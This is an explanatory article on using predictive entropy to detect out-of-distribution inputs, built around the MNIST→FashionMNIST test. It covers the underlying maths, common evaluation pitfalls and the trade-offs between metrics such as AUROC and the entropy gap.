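# Predictive entropy as a signal of out-of-distribution inputs, and the MNIST versus FashionMNIST test

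## What predictive entropy is and what the test asks of it

Predictive entropy measures how evenly a classifier spreads its probability over the classes. Practitioners use it as a warning that an input may be unlike the training data. For example, a neural network trained to read handwritten digits has ten outputs, one for each digit, so it labels even a photograph of a shoe as a digit. If the probabilities indicate that the label may be unreliable, the system can withhold it or pass the image to a person.

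A common test uses two public datasets, MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and FashionMNIST, which contains images of clothing, shoes and bags in the same format. Researchers train a network on MNIST, then compare the entropy of its predictions on FashionMNIST with the entropy on digits it has not seen before. Many papers treat clearly higher entropy on FashionMNIST as evidence that the network's uncertainty responds to unfamiliar input. Researchers also run the test in reverse, training on FashionMNIST and using MNIST as the unfamiliar input. The notation MNIST→FashionMNIST means that the network is trained on MNIST and tested on FashionMNIST.

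### From logits to entropy

For every image, the last layer of a classifier computes one real number per class, called a logit. A larger logit favours its class. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K for K classes into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax takes the exponential of each score, which makes it positive, and divides by the sum of the exponentials, which makes the results sum to one. The probabilities of the ten digits therefore sum to one even when the image is a shoe. The closest a softmax classifier can get to "none of these" is a probability of 10% for each digit.

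Predictive entropy condenses the K probabilities into a single number:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

A class with zero probability adds nothing to the sum. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. H is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K classes are equally likely. For ten classes, the maximum is ln 10, about 2.30 nats. Some papers use base-2 logarithms, which make the same maximum 3.32 bits, so a reader should check the unit before comparing published values.

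| Prediction over ten digits | Entropy (nats) | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 99% on one digit, the rest spread evenly | 0.08 | 3% |
| 50% on each of two digits | 0.69 | 30% |
| 10% on every digit | 2.30 | 100% |

The middle row could come from a sloppy 4 that might be a 9, which is ambiguous but not strange. The formula uses only the ten probabilities, not the image or its distance from the training data, so any link between entropy and unfamiliarity has to come from how the network assigns probabilities.

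Small differences between logits have a large effect on the probabilities and the entropy. If one logit is 5 units above nine equal ones, its class gets 94% of the probability and the entropy is 0.34 nats. If the lead is 10 units, the probability rises to 99.96% and the entropy drops to about 0.004 nats. An unfamiliar image can therefore get a confident label without extreme logits, as long as one logit is moderately higher than the others.

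For a single ordinary network, H is also called softmax entropy. Two common kinds of model combine several sets of probabilities. One is the deep ensemble, which consists of several networks trained separately on the same task. In the recipe that popularized the method, each network sees the whole training set and differs from the others only in its random starting weights and the order of its data, and the default is five networks. The ensemble's prediction is the plain average of the networks' probabilities.

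A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. To make a prediction, the user draws many sets of weights from that distribution, runs the image through the network with each set, and averages the resulting probabilities. Raina and Schmah drew 500 sets for each prediction in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025).

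In both cases, the predictions are averaged before the entropy is computed. Because of this order, predictive entropy reflects both disagreement between networks and uncertainty within each one. For example, if one network assigns all its probability to 3 and another assigns all of it to 5, each has an entropy of zero, but their average gives each digit a probability of one half and has an entropy of 0.69 nats. Raina and Schmah describe predictive entropy as a mixture of aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the input, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of data.

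### The two datasets

MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of the digits 0 to 9. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, describes it as a subset of a larger collection from NIST, the US standards institute. The digits are scaled to a common size and centred in greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. Census workers and high-school students wrote the digits.

FashionMNIST has exactly this format too. Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (*Fashion-MNIST*, 2017) built it from the online retailer Zalando's product photographs, as a harder replacement for MNIST that works with existing code once the download address is changed. It also has 60,000 training images, 10,000 test images and ten classes: T-shirt or top, trouser, pullover, dress, coat, sandal, shirt, sneaker, bag and ankle boot. Three of the ten classes are footwear, so the test does include showing shoes to a digit classifier.

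MNIST and FashionMNIST share some visual features because of how the FashionMNIST images were made from product photographs. Xiao and colleagues took the front view of each product, trimmed the margins, shrank the longer side to 28 pixels, and sharpened and centred the image. They then inverted the brightness and converted the image to greyscale. Since Zalando photographs its products on a light grey background, the inversion leaves a lighter object on a nearly black background, much like an MNIST digit. The team left out white products because they hardly stood out from the background in the photographs.

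The test requires that the two datasets share no classes, so that any label a digit classifier gives a clothing image is wrong, and vice versa. MNIST and FashionMNIST meet this requirement, but FashionMNIST is harder to classify. The best conventional classifier that Xiao and colleagues tried, a support vector machine, reached 89.7% accuracy on FashionMNIST and 97.3% on MNIST with the same settings. At this image size, pullovers, coats and shirts look more alike than most digits do. A model trained on FashionMNIST is therefore likely to be more uncertain about images from its own dataset than a model trained on MNIST, and the two directions of the test are not equivalent.

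### In-distribution and out-of-distribution, near and far

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same source as the training data. For a network trained on MNIST, the 10,000 MNIST test digits are ID even though they were not used in training. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source, and here its true class is usually one the model was not trained on.

The second half of that definition is a choice. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) separates two kinds of change. A covariate shift alters how the input looks but leaves its label valid, as when typed digits replace handwritten ones, and one would still want the network to classify these inputs correctly. A semantic shift brings in classes the model has no label for, as when a digit classifier is shown a sneaker. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues,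 2022), a benchmark that runs dozens of detection methods on the same tests, reserves the term OOD in image classification for inputs whose labels do not overlap with the training labels. FashionMNIST meets that condition for a network trained on MNIST.

Researchers also sort OOD inputs by difficulty. To a person, far OOD inputs look very different from the training data, and near OOD inputs look similar to it. Yang and colleagues classify FashionMNIST as near OOD for MNIST, citing the similar background style of the two datasets, although a handbag looks very different from a handwritten 6. They classify textures, scenes and photographs of objects as far OOD. In the same benchmark, FashionMNIST is far OOD for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object.

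Its successor, *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), explains in more detail that the far sets for CIFAR-10 are easier to detect because they differ from the training images in both meaning and low-level statistics. FashionMNIST differs from MNIST completely in meaning but only partly in low-level statistics, so the first criterion suggests "far OOD" and the second suggests "near OOD". A result on this pair labelled "near OOD" is weak evidence of how the same model would handle, for instance, handwritten letters.

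### The assumption and its origin

The test rests on the assumption that unfamiliar inputs lead to spread-out predictions. *Galaxy Morphology Classification* (2026), a paper on sorting galaxies by shape, still uses this assumption to explain why entropy is a useful baseline for detecting OOD inputs, though it says only that such inputs "often" produce more uncertain predictions than ID ones.

Two papers from late 2016 did much to establish the practice. In October, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed a simple detector in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. It scores each input by its largest softmax probability and treats a low score as a sign that the input is misclassified or out-of-distribution. They also tried scoring inputs by the divergence of the softmax probabilities from a uniform distribution, and the results closely tracked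 those of the largest probability. For a fixed number of classes K, that divergence equals ln K minus the entropy, so it ranks inputs in exactly the reverse order of entropy.

For MNIST, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a fully connected network with three layers of 256 units, which misclassified 1.69% of the test digits. They also fed it handwritten characters from many alphabets (the Omniglot dataset), letters in various typefaces (notMNIST), greyscale photographs and two kinds of random noise. The highest probability it gave any class averaged 92% on the notMNIST letters and 91% on Gaussian noise, compared with 86% on the digits it misclassified. With an average of 92%, the average entropy can be at most about 0.45 nats, a fifth of the maximum, however the remaining 8% is distributed.

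The detector still worked fairly well. Most digits received even higher probabilities than the letters did, so in a random pair of one digit and one letter, the digit had the higher score about 85% of the time (this percentage is the AUROC, a standard measure of separation). Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that the softmax probability is a poor direct measure of confidence, but that comparing it with typical values for ID inputs can still reveal many foreign ones. Entropy was higher on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones but still not high, so their result supports a weaker assumption than the one people often attach to the test.

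In December, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) used entropy itself as the measure in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. To check whether a network "knows what it knows", they trained ensembles on MNIST and plotted histograms of predictive entropy for MNIST digits and NotMNIST letters. They compared the ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout, which averages repeated passes through one network while randomly switching off some of its units. Both methods gave low entropy on digits. On letters, adding networks to the ensemble raised entropy much faster than adding passes did with dropout, and dropout still gave a cluster of letters entropy near zero. The networks in the ensemble agreed most about the letter I, which looks like a 1.

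Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had no true probabilities for the letters to compare the predictions with, and wrote only that they expected predictions "to be closer to uniform on unseen classes". One can check a digit classifier's probabilities on digits against how often it is right, but it is never right on letters, so the experimenter has to decide to treat a flat prediction as the good one. No label in the data confirms that decision, though it is sensible if the purpose is to catch out-of-distribution inputs.

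Neither paper used FashionMNIST, which was released in August 2017. It easily replaced notMNIST in this test and is still paired with MNIST. *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors* (Margaryan and Hamelryck, February 2026) trained small BNNs on MNIST, used FashionMNIST as the OOD set and scored both by predictive entropy. Its plots of the entropy distributions include a close-up of the range from 0 to 0.12 nats, because part of the difference between the datasets is in very confident predictions. A prediction that gives one digit 99% probability falls within that range.

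### What ordinary training leaves open

The usual training procedure does not require high entropy on unseen kinds of input. A classifier normally learns by minimising cross-entropy, the average of −ln p(correct class) over the training examples. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets the best expected score when its probabilities match the true frequencies of the labels. This is a good reason to hope for accurate probabilities on digits, but the expectation is taken over the source of the training data, which contains no shoes. Two networks could assign identical probabilities to every digit, while one gives a sneaker 99.9% for "7" and the other gives it 10% for each digit. Their training loss would be the same. The architecture, the random starting weights and other choices outside the data term of the loss determine which kind of network training produces.

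Li and colleagues build a broad critique on this point. A network trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane as one of them if the airplane has a feature that separates the two animals, because the network had no reason to learn how both differ from aircraft. In their terms, entropy measures whether the model is unsure which of its known labels to assign, while the user wants to know whether the input comes from outside the training distribution. Such inputs often do produce high entropy, which is why the 2016 experiments succeeded as far as they did, but training does not ensure that they will.

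One can add the missing demand explicitly. A method called outlier exposure supplies a second set of images during training and minimises

L = (cross-entropy on ID images) + α · (cross-entropy to a uniform target on outlier images)

where α sets the weight of the second term. That term is smallest when the model gives every class an equal share on the outliers, which is the state of maximum entropy. In ordinary training α is zero, in effect, and high entropy on a shoe is at best a by-product.

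The difference in entropy between familiar and unfamiliar images is a by-product of training and can vary from run to run. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026), which proposes a different training loss, compares it with ordinary cross-entropy on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. With ordinary cross-entropy, some of the five random seeds produced networks that labelled the house numbers with high confidence, and the entropy difference collapsed on those runs.

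## Running the test step by step

The only way to learn how a particular network treats unfamiliar images is to test it on some. The code for the procedure fits on a page. Most mistakes change the result without producing an error message, and several make a model look better than it is.

### Choosing a direction and training the network

The first step is to choose the training dataset. In *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) trained on FashionMNIST and used MNIST as the OOD set because this pair is notably difficult. They considered MNIST against NotMNIST much simpler. To compare a new model with published results, it is necessary to use the same training and OOD sets as those results. Otherwise, it is best to run the test in both directions and report the results separately. A table heading such as "MNIST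 vs FashionMNIST" doesn't show which dataset the network was trained on, but the classifier's accuracy usually does. Accuracy of 98% or more suggests MNIST, while accuracy in the low nineties suggests FashionMNIST.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues randomly set aside 5,000 of the 60,000 training images for validation, used them to choose their settings, then retrained on all 60,000. After training, the experimenter records accuracy on the 10,000 ID test images. Van Amersfoort and colleagues' small convolutional network with an ordinary softmax output reached 92.4% on FashionMNIST. A similar network in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reached 92.3%. A much lower figure suggests an undertrained network, whose entropy may be high on all inputs.

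Every OOD result should also come with the classifier's accuracy. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that a method that changes training also changes which inputs the classifier gets wrong, so its uncertainty scores cannot be judged apart from its accuracy. For example, Margaryan and Hamelryck got clearly better OOD separation from their compact layers than from ordinary convolutional ones, but slightly lower accuracy.

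### One pipeline for both test sets

From here on the weights stay fixed, and both test sets must go through exactly the same processing. Most code first normalises the pixels by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, these constants are about 0.131 and 0.308 for MNIST, and about 0.286 and 0.353 for FashionMNIST. The OOD images must be normalised with the training set's constants. A digit classifier in use applies the MNIST constants to every input, because its builders could not know in advance which inputs would not be digits.

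It is easy to normalise the OOD images with the wrong constants, because code copied from a FashionMNIST tutorial includes the FashionMNIST constants. A black background pixel then becomes −0.81 instead of the −0.42 it has in every digit. The digit network never saw a background of −0.81 in training, so every clothing image differs from the training data in a way that has nothing to do with clothing. One can check for this error by computing the mean and standard deviation of the OOD pixels after normalisation. For a network trained on MNIST and tested on FashionMNIST, they should be near 0.50 and 1.15. For the reverse test, they should be near −0.44 and 0.87. Values of 0 and 1 mean that the code used the OOD set's own constants.

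The pixel range is also worth reporting, because it may affect the result. Ren and colleagues used two generative models, which estimate how probable an image is rather than classify it. They trained one on ordinary clothing images and the other on copies with random noise added, then scored each image by the ratio of the two estimates. On FashionMNIST→MNIST, this score had an AUROC of 0.994 with raw pixel values and 0.936 with pixels rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The rescaled version also trained for twelve times as many steps, so the rescaling may not explain the whole drop.

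Batch normalisation causes a subtler error. Many networks contain layers that standardise their internal activations:

output = γ · (z − mean) / √(variance + ε) + β

where γ and β are learned and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In training mode, the mean and variance come from the batch, the group of images that the network is processing together. In evaluation mode, they are fixed values gathered during training. The test needs evaluation mode. Test code usually runs one dataset at a time, so in training mode a batch of 128 sneakers would supply its own statistics, and these reveal that the whole batch is foreign. Van Amersfoort and colleagues object that a real system is unlikely to receive a full batch of unrelated OOD images. They add that a single image with very different activations is enough to make its entire batch easy to detect. In their judgement, skipping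 either evaluation mode or the shared pixel normalisation makes the problem "artificially simple".

They do not give figures for the size of the effect, but *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (Song, Song and Ermon, 2019) measures it in generative models. Song and colleagues trained one on FashionMNIST and reported its estimates in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more probable image.

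| Test images | Evaluation mode | Training mode |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (ID) | 2.92 | 2.94 |
| MNIST (OOD) | 1.74 | 9.47 |

In evaluation mode, the model assigned higher probability to digits than to the clothing images it was trained on. Switching to training mode barely changed the probability of the clothing images but made the digits extremely improbable. The effect grew with the share of OOD images in the batch. Song and colleagues deliberately used it to detect OOD images, which is legitimate if one discloses it and if OOD images arrive in groups in the actual application.

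*DisCoPatch* (2025) describes the same dependence in a detector trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The detector reliably separated ID from OOD images only when it used batch statistics instead of the fixed ones. This held even in batches of one, so shrinking the batch does not solve the problem. The direction of the error is less certain for a classifier's entropy, because standardising a batch of OOD images can also bring their activations back into the familiar range. In either case, an image's score can depend on the other images in its batch. A simple check is to score the same hundred images one at a time, then together, then mixed with images from the other dataset. In evaluation mode, the entropies agree up to rounding.

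Monte Carlo dropout needs its dropout layers active at test time. In PyTorch, a common programming library for neural networks, putting the whole model into training mode activates dropout but also switches batch normalisation to training mode. Putting the model in evaluation mode and then reactivating only the dropout layers avoids this problem.

### Computing one entropy per image

The textbook formula, −Σ p ln p, causes trouble when probabilities are tiny. In 32-bit arithmetic, a logit more than about 104 below the largest gives a probability of exactly zero, and 0 · ln 0 yields "not a number". It is safer to compute the logarithms directly from the logits:

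ln pᵢ = zᵢ − m − ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ − m), where m is the largest logit

Libraries provide a log-softmax function that computes the log-probabilities ln pᵢ directly from the logits. The entropy is then −Σ exp(ln pᵢ) · ln pᵢ. Every logarithm is finite, so a class whose probability underflows to zero correctly contributes zero to the sum.

Much code instead protects the logarithm with a small constant. One version raises every probability to at least, say, 10⁻⁷. With ten classes, no entropy can then fall below about 0.000015 nats. A prediction whose top logit leads nine equal ones by 20 has a true entropy of about 4 × 10⁻⁷, and one with a lead of 30 has about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, but the code returns 0.000015 for both. Another version computes ln(p + 10⁻⁸), which in 64-bit arithmetic gives the prediction with a lead of 30 a slightly negative entropy, although entropy cannot be negative. Neither error visibly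 changes the mean entropy of a dataset, but both affect rankings because confident predictions that should differ become tied or distorted, and a good digit classifier can make many confident predictions. A histogram with a spike at one exact minimum, or with any value below zero, reveals the problem.

Numerical precision has similar effects. Jaeger and colleagues found that storing logits as 16-bit numbers to save disk space damaged their rankings, and that the 32-bit default could too. They scored images by the largest softmax probability, which rounds to exactly 1 when the network is very confident. With a vision transformer (a large modern image network) on CIFAR-10, rounding at 32 bits affected 82% of the test images. The AUROC for telling wrong predictions from right ones fell from 94.9% at 64 bits to 85.9% at 32 and 69.3% at 16. For a smaller convolutional network on the same images,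 the loss at 32 bits was negligible. Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting logits to 64 bits before the softmax.

Rounding affects entropy less than it affects the largest probability, because the nine small probabilities keep their values after the largest has rounded to 1. Converting to higher precision is still worthwhile because it takes almost no extra computation, but it should be done before saving, since it cannot restore digits already lost in a 16-bit file. *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (2025) found the same kind of false ties in document search, where 16-bit scores made the measured quality of a ranking unstable.

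### Averaging first, entropy second

The test for a deep ensemble or BNN applies softmax to each set of logits, averages the resulting probabilities, and then computes the entropy of the average. *JUCAL* (2026) writes out the first two steps for an ensemble. Suppose five networks trained on digits receive an image of a sneaker, and each gives 90% probability to one digit and spreads the other 10% evenly over the remaining nine. They may all favour the same digit, or each may favour a different one.

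| Order of operations | All favour the same digit | Each favours a different digit |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities, then take the entropy | 0.54 nats | 1.82 nats |
| Take each entropy, then average | 0.54 nats | 0.54 nats |
| Average the logits, apply softmax, then take the entropy | 0.54 nats | 2.21 nats |

Computing each network's entropy before averaging gives the same answer in both cases, because each network's prediction is equally confident in both. The result leaves out all the disagreement between the networks. The amount left out, 1.28 nats in the second case, is the mutual information. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) defines it the same way, as the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy.

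With confident networks, averaging the entropies instead of the predictions can remove almost all the benefit of an ensemble. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, reports that in the 2016 ensemble experiments a single network's entropy stayed close to zero even on OOD inputs, so the mean of such entropies would also have stayed near zero however many networks were added. Comparing the ensemble's mean entropy on the OOD set with the mean for its members can reveal this mistake. The entropy of the averaged prediction is never smaller than the average of the members' entropies, and it is larger whenever their predictions differ. If the two figures are identical to several decimals, the code has probably averaged the entropies.

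Some researchers deliberately average logits instead of probabilities. *Diversifying Deep Ensembles* (2023) scores images by the largest averaged logit, and this rule also improved OOD detection in competing ensembles. Comparing an ensemble that averages logits with one that averages probabilities is therefore unfair.

### Saving the values and repeating the run

The two test sets together yield 20,000 entropies per run. All of them are worth saving, along with each image's index, dataset, predicted class and, for ID images, true class, because a histogram, an AUROC or a list of the most confidently misclassified shoes cannot be computed from a mean alone. For an ensemble of five, saving every network's ten logits takes about 8 megabytes at 64 bits per value and allows any of the three calculations above to be redone. For a BNN with 500 weight samples, the logits take about 800 megabytes,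 so one may prefer to keep only the averaged probabilities and the average entropy.

Counting the saved values reveals some common mistakes, such as a data loader dropping an incomplete last batch. With batches of 128, this leaves 9,984 images instead of 10,000. Another mistake is using training images as the ID group. The network was fitted to those images, so their entropy is too low and the gap is too large. Accuracy computed from the saved ID predictions will then exceed the recorded test accuracy.

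Then the whole procedure, including training, starts again with a new random seed. Ren and colleagues ran their FashionMNIST→MNIST experiment ten times, and softmax entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.746 with a standard error of 0.027. This implies a standard deviation of about 0.085 between runs, so two runs of the same method could easily differ by 0.1. *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) likewise found high variance among ten networks trained on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their seed.

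Such variation can change which method appears best. *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) repeated a related test, in which some classes of a dataset serve as the OOD set, 1,000 times on each of several colour-image datasets. It then calculated how often each method would rank first if only five trials were run. On one dataset and metric, every method, including the plain softmax baseline, had a more than 15% chance of ranking first.

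The MNIST pair needs at least five seeds, and ten are practical because the networks are small. The error bar should show the spread across separate training runs. One computed from the 20,000 images of a single run can be tiny, and it leaves out the variation between runs, which matters when comparing training methods. Ensembles take more compute, since five independent ensembles of five require training 25 networks. Ren and colleagues instead drew repeated samples from 30 trained networks, and warned that this may understate the true error.

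### Choosing settings without the OOD test set

Softmax entropy has no settings of its own, but it depends on every choice that shapes the logits, such as the number of training epochs, the weight decay or the dropout rate. If a researcher checks the entropy gap after every epoch and keeps the network with the largest gap, the OOD test set has helped select the model, and the result no longer estimates performance on inputs nobody anticipated. Van Amersfoort and colleagues give the extreme case, in which a researcher who can use the OOD set in advance simply trains a classifier to tell the two datasets apart.

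Most settings can be chosen by accuracy on ID validation images, but this fails for settings that trade accuracy against sensitivity to unfamiliar input. For those, both the 2019 and the 2020 paper used a third dataset, NotMNIST, and kept MNIST for the final test. Ren and colleagues used NotMNIST to choose the amounts of noise and regularisation for the generative model they trained on noisy images. Van Amersfoort and colleagues used it to set the weight of a penalty that keeps their network responsive to changes in the input.

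In the 2020 paper, a weight of 0.05 gave the best AUROC on both NotMNIST and MNIST, which van Amersfoort and colleagues took as support for the strategy. This support is thin, because a weight of 0.5 matched it to three decimals on NotMNIST (0.946) but did worse on MNIST (0.932, against 0.955). AUROC on NotMNIST therefore gave no reason to choose 0.05 over 0.5, although accuracy slightly favoured 0.05. They also caution that NotMNIST results can't be relied on to carry over in general.

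For their colour-image experiment they therefore used no OOD data. They measured how well the model's uncertainty separated its correct from its incorrect predictions on ID validation images, and chose the penalty weight that did this best. That weight also gave strong OOD detection. They prefer this approach because a suitable third dataset is hard to find in practice, for instance when the unfamiliar input is a scan showing a new disease. The approach needs enough misclassified validation images to choose the weight. A model with 92.4% accuracy makes about 380 mistakes on 5,000 FashionMNIST validation images, whereas an MNIST network as accurate as Hendrycks and Gimpel's makes only about 85 on the same number. The approach also assumes that a model that is uncertain about a shirt that looks like a coat will be uncertain about a digit.

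A researcher can also make OOD examples. When Ren and colleagues replaced NotMNIST with clothing images with 2% of the pixels randomly altered, they selected different settings, and the final AUROC was 0.958 instead of 0.996. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) show in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* that the choice of tuning set can change the ranking of detectors. They suggest leaving some classes out of training and treating those as OOD. For CIFAR-10, they trained 50 networks with one to five of the ten classes removed, tuned each detector on them, and applied it to the network trained on all ten. One detector with three adjustable values reached an AUROC of 94% on MNIST when tuned this way, compared with 78% when tuned on random noise. Detectors with a single adjustable value gained less, and sometimes nothing. A researcher could do the same for the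 MNIST pair, for example by training on eight kinds of clothing and tuning on the other two.

Results on a dataset used for tuning no longer count as a test. Readers can judge any reported setting by asking whether the researchers could have chosen it before loading the first OOD test image.

### The procedure in brief

The pseudocode below covers a single network (M = 1) and an ensemble. For a BNN, the M networks are M weight samples from one trained model.

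```
mean, std = pixel statistics of the ID training images
fix all settings without the OOD test set

for each run:
    train M networks on the ID training set, each with a new seed
    put every network in evaluation mode
    for each dataset in (ID test set, OOD test set):
        for each image x:
            x = (x - mean) / std              # same constants for both
            for m = 1..M:
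                logp[m] = log_softmax(to_64_bit(network[m](x)))
            logp_avg = logsumexp(logp over m) - ln(M)
            H = -sum(exp(logp_avg) * logp_avg)
            save run, dataset, index, true class, predicted class, H
    save ID test accuracy
```

The line with logsumexp averages the probabilities without leaving logarithms, and for M = 1 it changes nothing.

Published accounts often omit details readers need. *A View on Out-of-Distribution Identification from a Statistical Testing Theory Perspective* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) reports an AUROC of 84.8% for softmax entropy on the MNIST→FashionMNIST test, using an equal mix of the two datasets. The main text describes the model only as a convolutional classifier and doesn't give its accuracy, the normalisation or the number of runs, though the code is public. The paper's best method beat entropy by half a percentage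 point, which is hard to interpret without knowing how much results varied between runs.

A report of the test should state:

- the training dataset and the OOD dataset, with the number of test images from each
- the architecture, the training procedure and the ID test accuracy
- the pixel range and the normalisation constants, and confirmation that both test sets received the same ones
- the mode of the batch-normalisation and dropout layers at test time
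- the number of networks or weight samples, and whether the code averaged probabilities, logits or entropies
- the unit of entropy, the numerical precision and any constant inside the logarithm
- how the researchers chose each setting, and on which data
- the number of independent training runs and the spread between them, labelled as a standard deviation or a standard error

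## Measuring the gap: mean difference, AUROC and error rates

The test produces one list of entropies for the ID images and another for the OOD images. Most papers summarize the two lists with a difference between means, a measure of ranking called AUROC, or an error rate called FPR95. Which of two models scores better can depend on the measure used.

### The entropy gap and AUROC

The entropy gap is the mean predictive entropy on the OOD images minus the mean on the ID images:

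gap = mean(H on OOD) − mean(H on ID)

A positive gap means that the model is less certain about OOD images on average. With ten classes the gap cannot exceed 2.30 nats.

AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Suppose a system flags every image whose entropy exceeds some threshold. Each threshold catches a certain share of the OOD images and wrongly flags a certain share of the ID images. Plotting the first share against the second for every possible threshold gives the curve, and the area under it equals the chance that a random OOD image has higher entropy than a random ID image, with ties counting half:

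AUROC = P(H on OOD > H on ID) + ½ · P(H on OOD = H on ID)

A value of 1 means that every OOD image has higher entropy than every ID image. Random scores get 0.5 on average, and a value below 0.5 means that the ranking is more often wrong than right. Two test sets of 10,000 images form 100 million pairs, but sorting gives the same answer quickly. If R is the sum of the ranks of the n OOD images among all n + m images, counting from the lowest entropy and giving tied images their average rank, then

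AUROC = (R − n(n + 1)/2) / (n · m)

The entropies enter this formula only through their ranks. Halving every entropy therefore halves the gap and leaves AUROC unchanged.

Two hypothetical models show how much the measures can differ. Both give every ID image an entropy of 0.01 nats. Model A gives every OOD image 0.02 nats. Model B gives half the OOD images 2.0 nats and the other half 0.001.

| | Model A | Model B |
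|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy on ID images | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mean entropy on OOD images | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Entropy gap | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.5 |

Model B's gap is 99 times as large as Model A's, but its AUROC is no better than guessing because half of the OOD images rank below every ID image. Model A ranks every OOD image above every ID image, although its gap would be too small to see on most plots.

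AUROC also doesn't measure how precisely the threshold must be set. Model B can catch half of the OOD images without a false alarm at any threshold between 0.01 and 2.0 nats, which no guessing method can do. Model A works only if the threshold is between 0.01 and 0.02. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) object to AUROC because it depends on how much the two groups of scores overlap, and ignores the distance between them once they no longer overlap. A wider gap between the groups leaves more room for error in choosing a threshold.

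They propose a measure called AUTC, the area under the threshold curve. It takes scores between 0 and 1, plots the rate of false alarms and the rate of misses against the threshold, and averages the areas under the two curves. Lower is better. The area under the false-alarm curve is simply the mean score of the ID images, and the area under the miss curve is one minus the mean score of the OOD images. If the score is entropy divided by its maximum, ln K, it follows that

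AUTC = ½ − gap / (2 ln K)

AUTC is therefore the entropy gap on another scale and has the same weakness. Model A gets 0.498 and Model B gets 0.285. Lower is better, so Model B wins even though it ranks half of the OOD images below all the ID ones. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues advise reporting error rates at a fixed threshold alongside AUTC.

### A shrinking gap with a stable ranking

In trained networks, too, the gap and AUROC do not always change together. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, trained fully connected networks of increasing width on MNIST and used FashionMNIST as one of the OOD sets. The two hidden layers ranged from 64 and 32 units in the narrowest network to 8,192 and 4,096 in the widest. For each width, Kirsch trained an ensemble of ten networks for 100 epochs and computed the entropy of its averaged prediction.

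| Width | Accuracy on MNIST | Entropy gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 98.0% | 0.482 | 0.833 |
| ×2 | 98.4% | 0.420 | 0.841 |
| ×4 | 98.6% | 0.362 | 0.845 |
| ×8 | 98.5% | 0.329 | 0.847 |
| ×32 | 98.7% | 0.285 | 0.851 |
| ×64 | 98.6% | 0.280 | 0.851 |
| ×128 | 98.5% | 0.275 | 0.851 |

From the narrowest network to the widest, the gap fell by 43% while AUROC rose by 0.018. Kirsch reports one figure per width and doesn't show how much results vary between repeated ensembles, so the small rise in AUROC could be due to chance. The gap fell with each increase in width, but the ranking did not get worse. Someone who judged these models by the gap alone would pick the narrowest, which has the lowest accuracy and AUROC.

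The wider ensembles were more certain about both datasets, but their uncertainty fell by a larger proportion on MNIST. Kirsch reports that mean mutual information, which measures disagreement between the networks, fell from 0.040 to 0.010 on MNIST and from 0.228 to 0.110 on FashionMNIST. The difference between the two datasets' means roughly halved, while the ratio of the FashionMNIST mean to the MNIST mean doubled from about 6 to about 12.

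A textbook case shows why a smaller gap need not hurt the ranking. If the entropies in each group followed a normal distribution with standard deviations σ_ID and σ_OOD, then

AUROC = Φ(gap / √(σ_ID² + σ_OOD²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. AUROC would depend on the gap relative to the spread, so it could rise while the gap shrank if the spread shrank faster. Real entropies pile up near zero and are far from normal, so the formula will not reproduce Kirsch's values.

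Kirsch tentatively suggests that a wide network already works like an ensemble. Its layers average over many units, which may cancel out differences that would otherwise make separately trained networks disagree. To test this, Kirsch searched a single network of width ×64 for ten different subsets of its weights that each classified digits well. Together, the ten subsets had a larger entropy gap than the full network but separated the two datasets less well. Kirsch considers the results consistent with the explanation but not proof of it.

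The width experiment repeats one in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* by Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), who varied the width of the networks and the number of training images. They scored images by mutual information instead of entropy. On MNIST→FashionMNIST, the mean difference stayed positive everywhere but shrank as the networks in an ensemble grew. On CIFAR-10, with SVHN house numbers as the OOD set, it turned negative for large networks trained on few images and for small networks trained on many. AUROC fell below 0.5 in the same regions. A falling mean difference is therefore a good reason to check the ranking, though it does not prove that the ranking has got worse.

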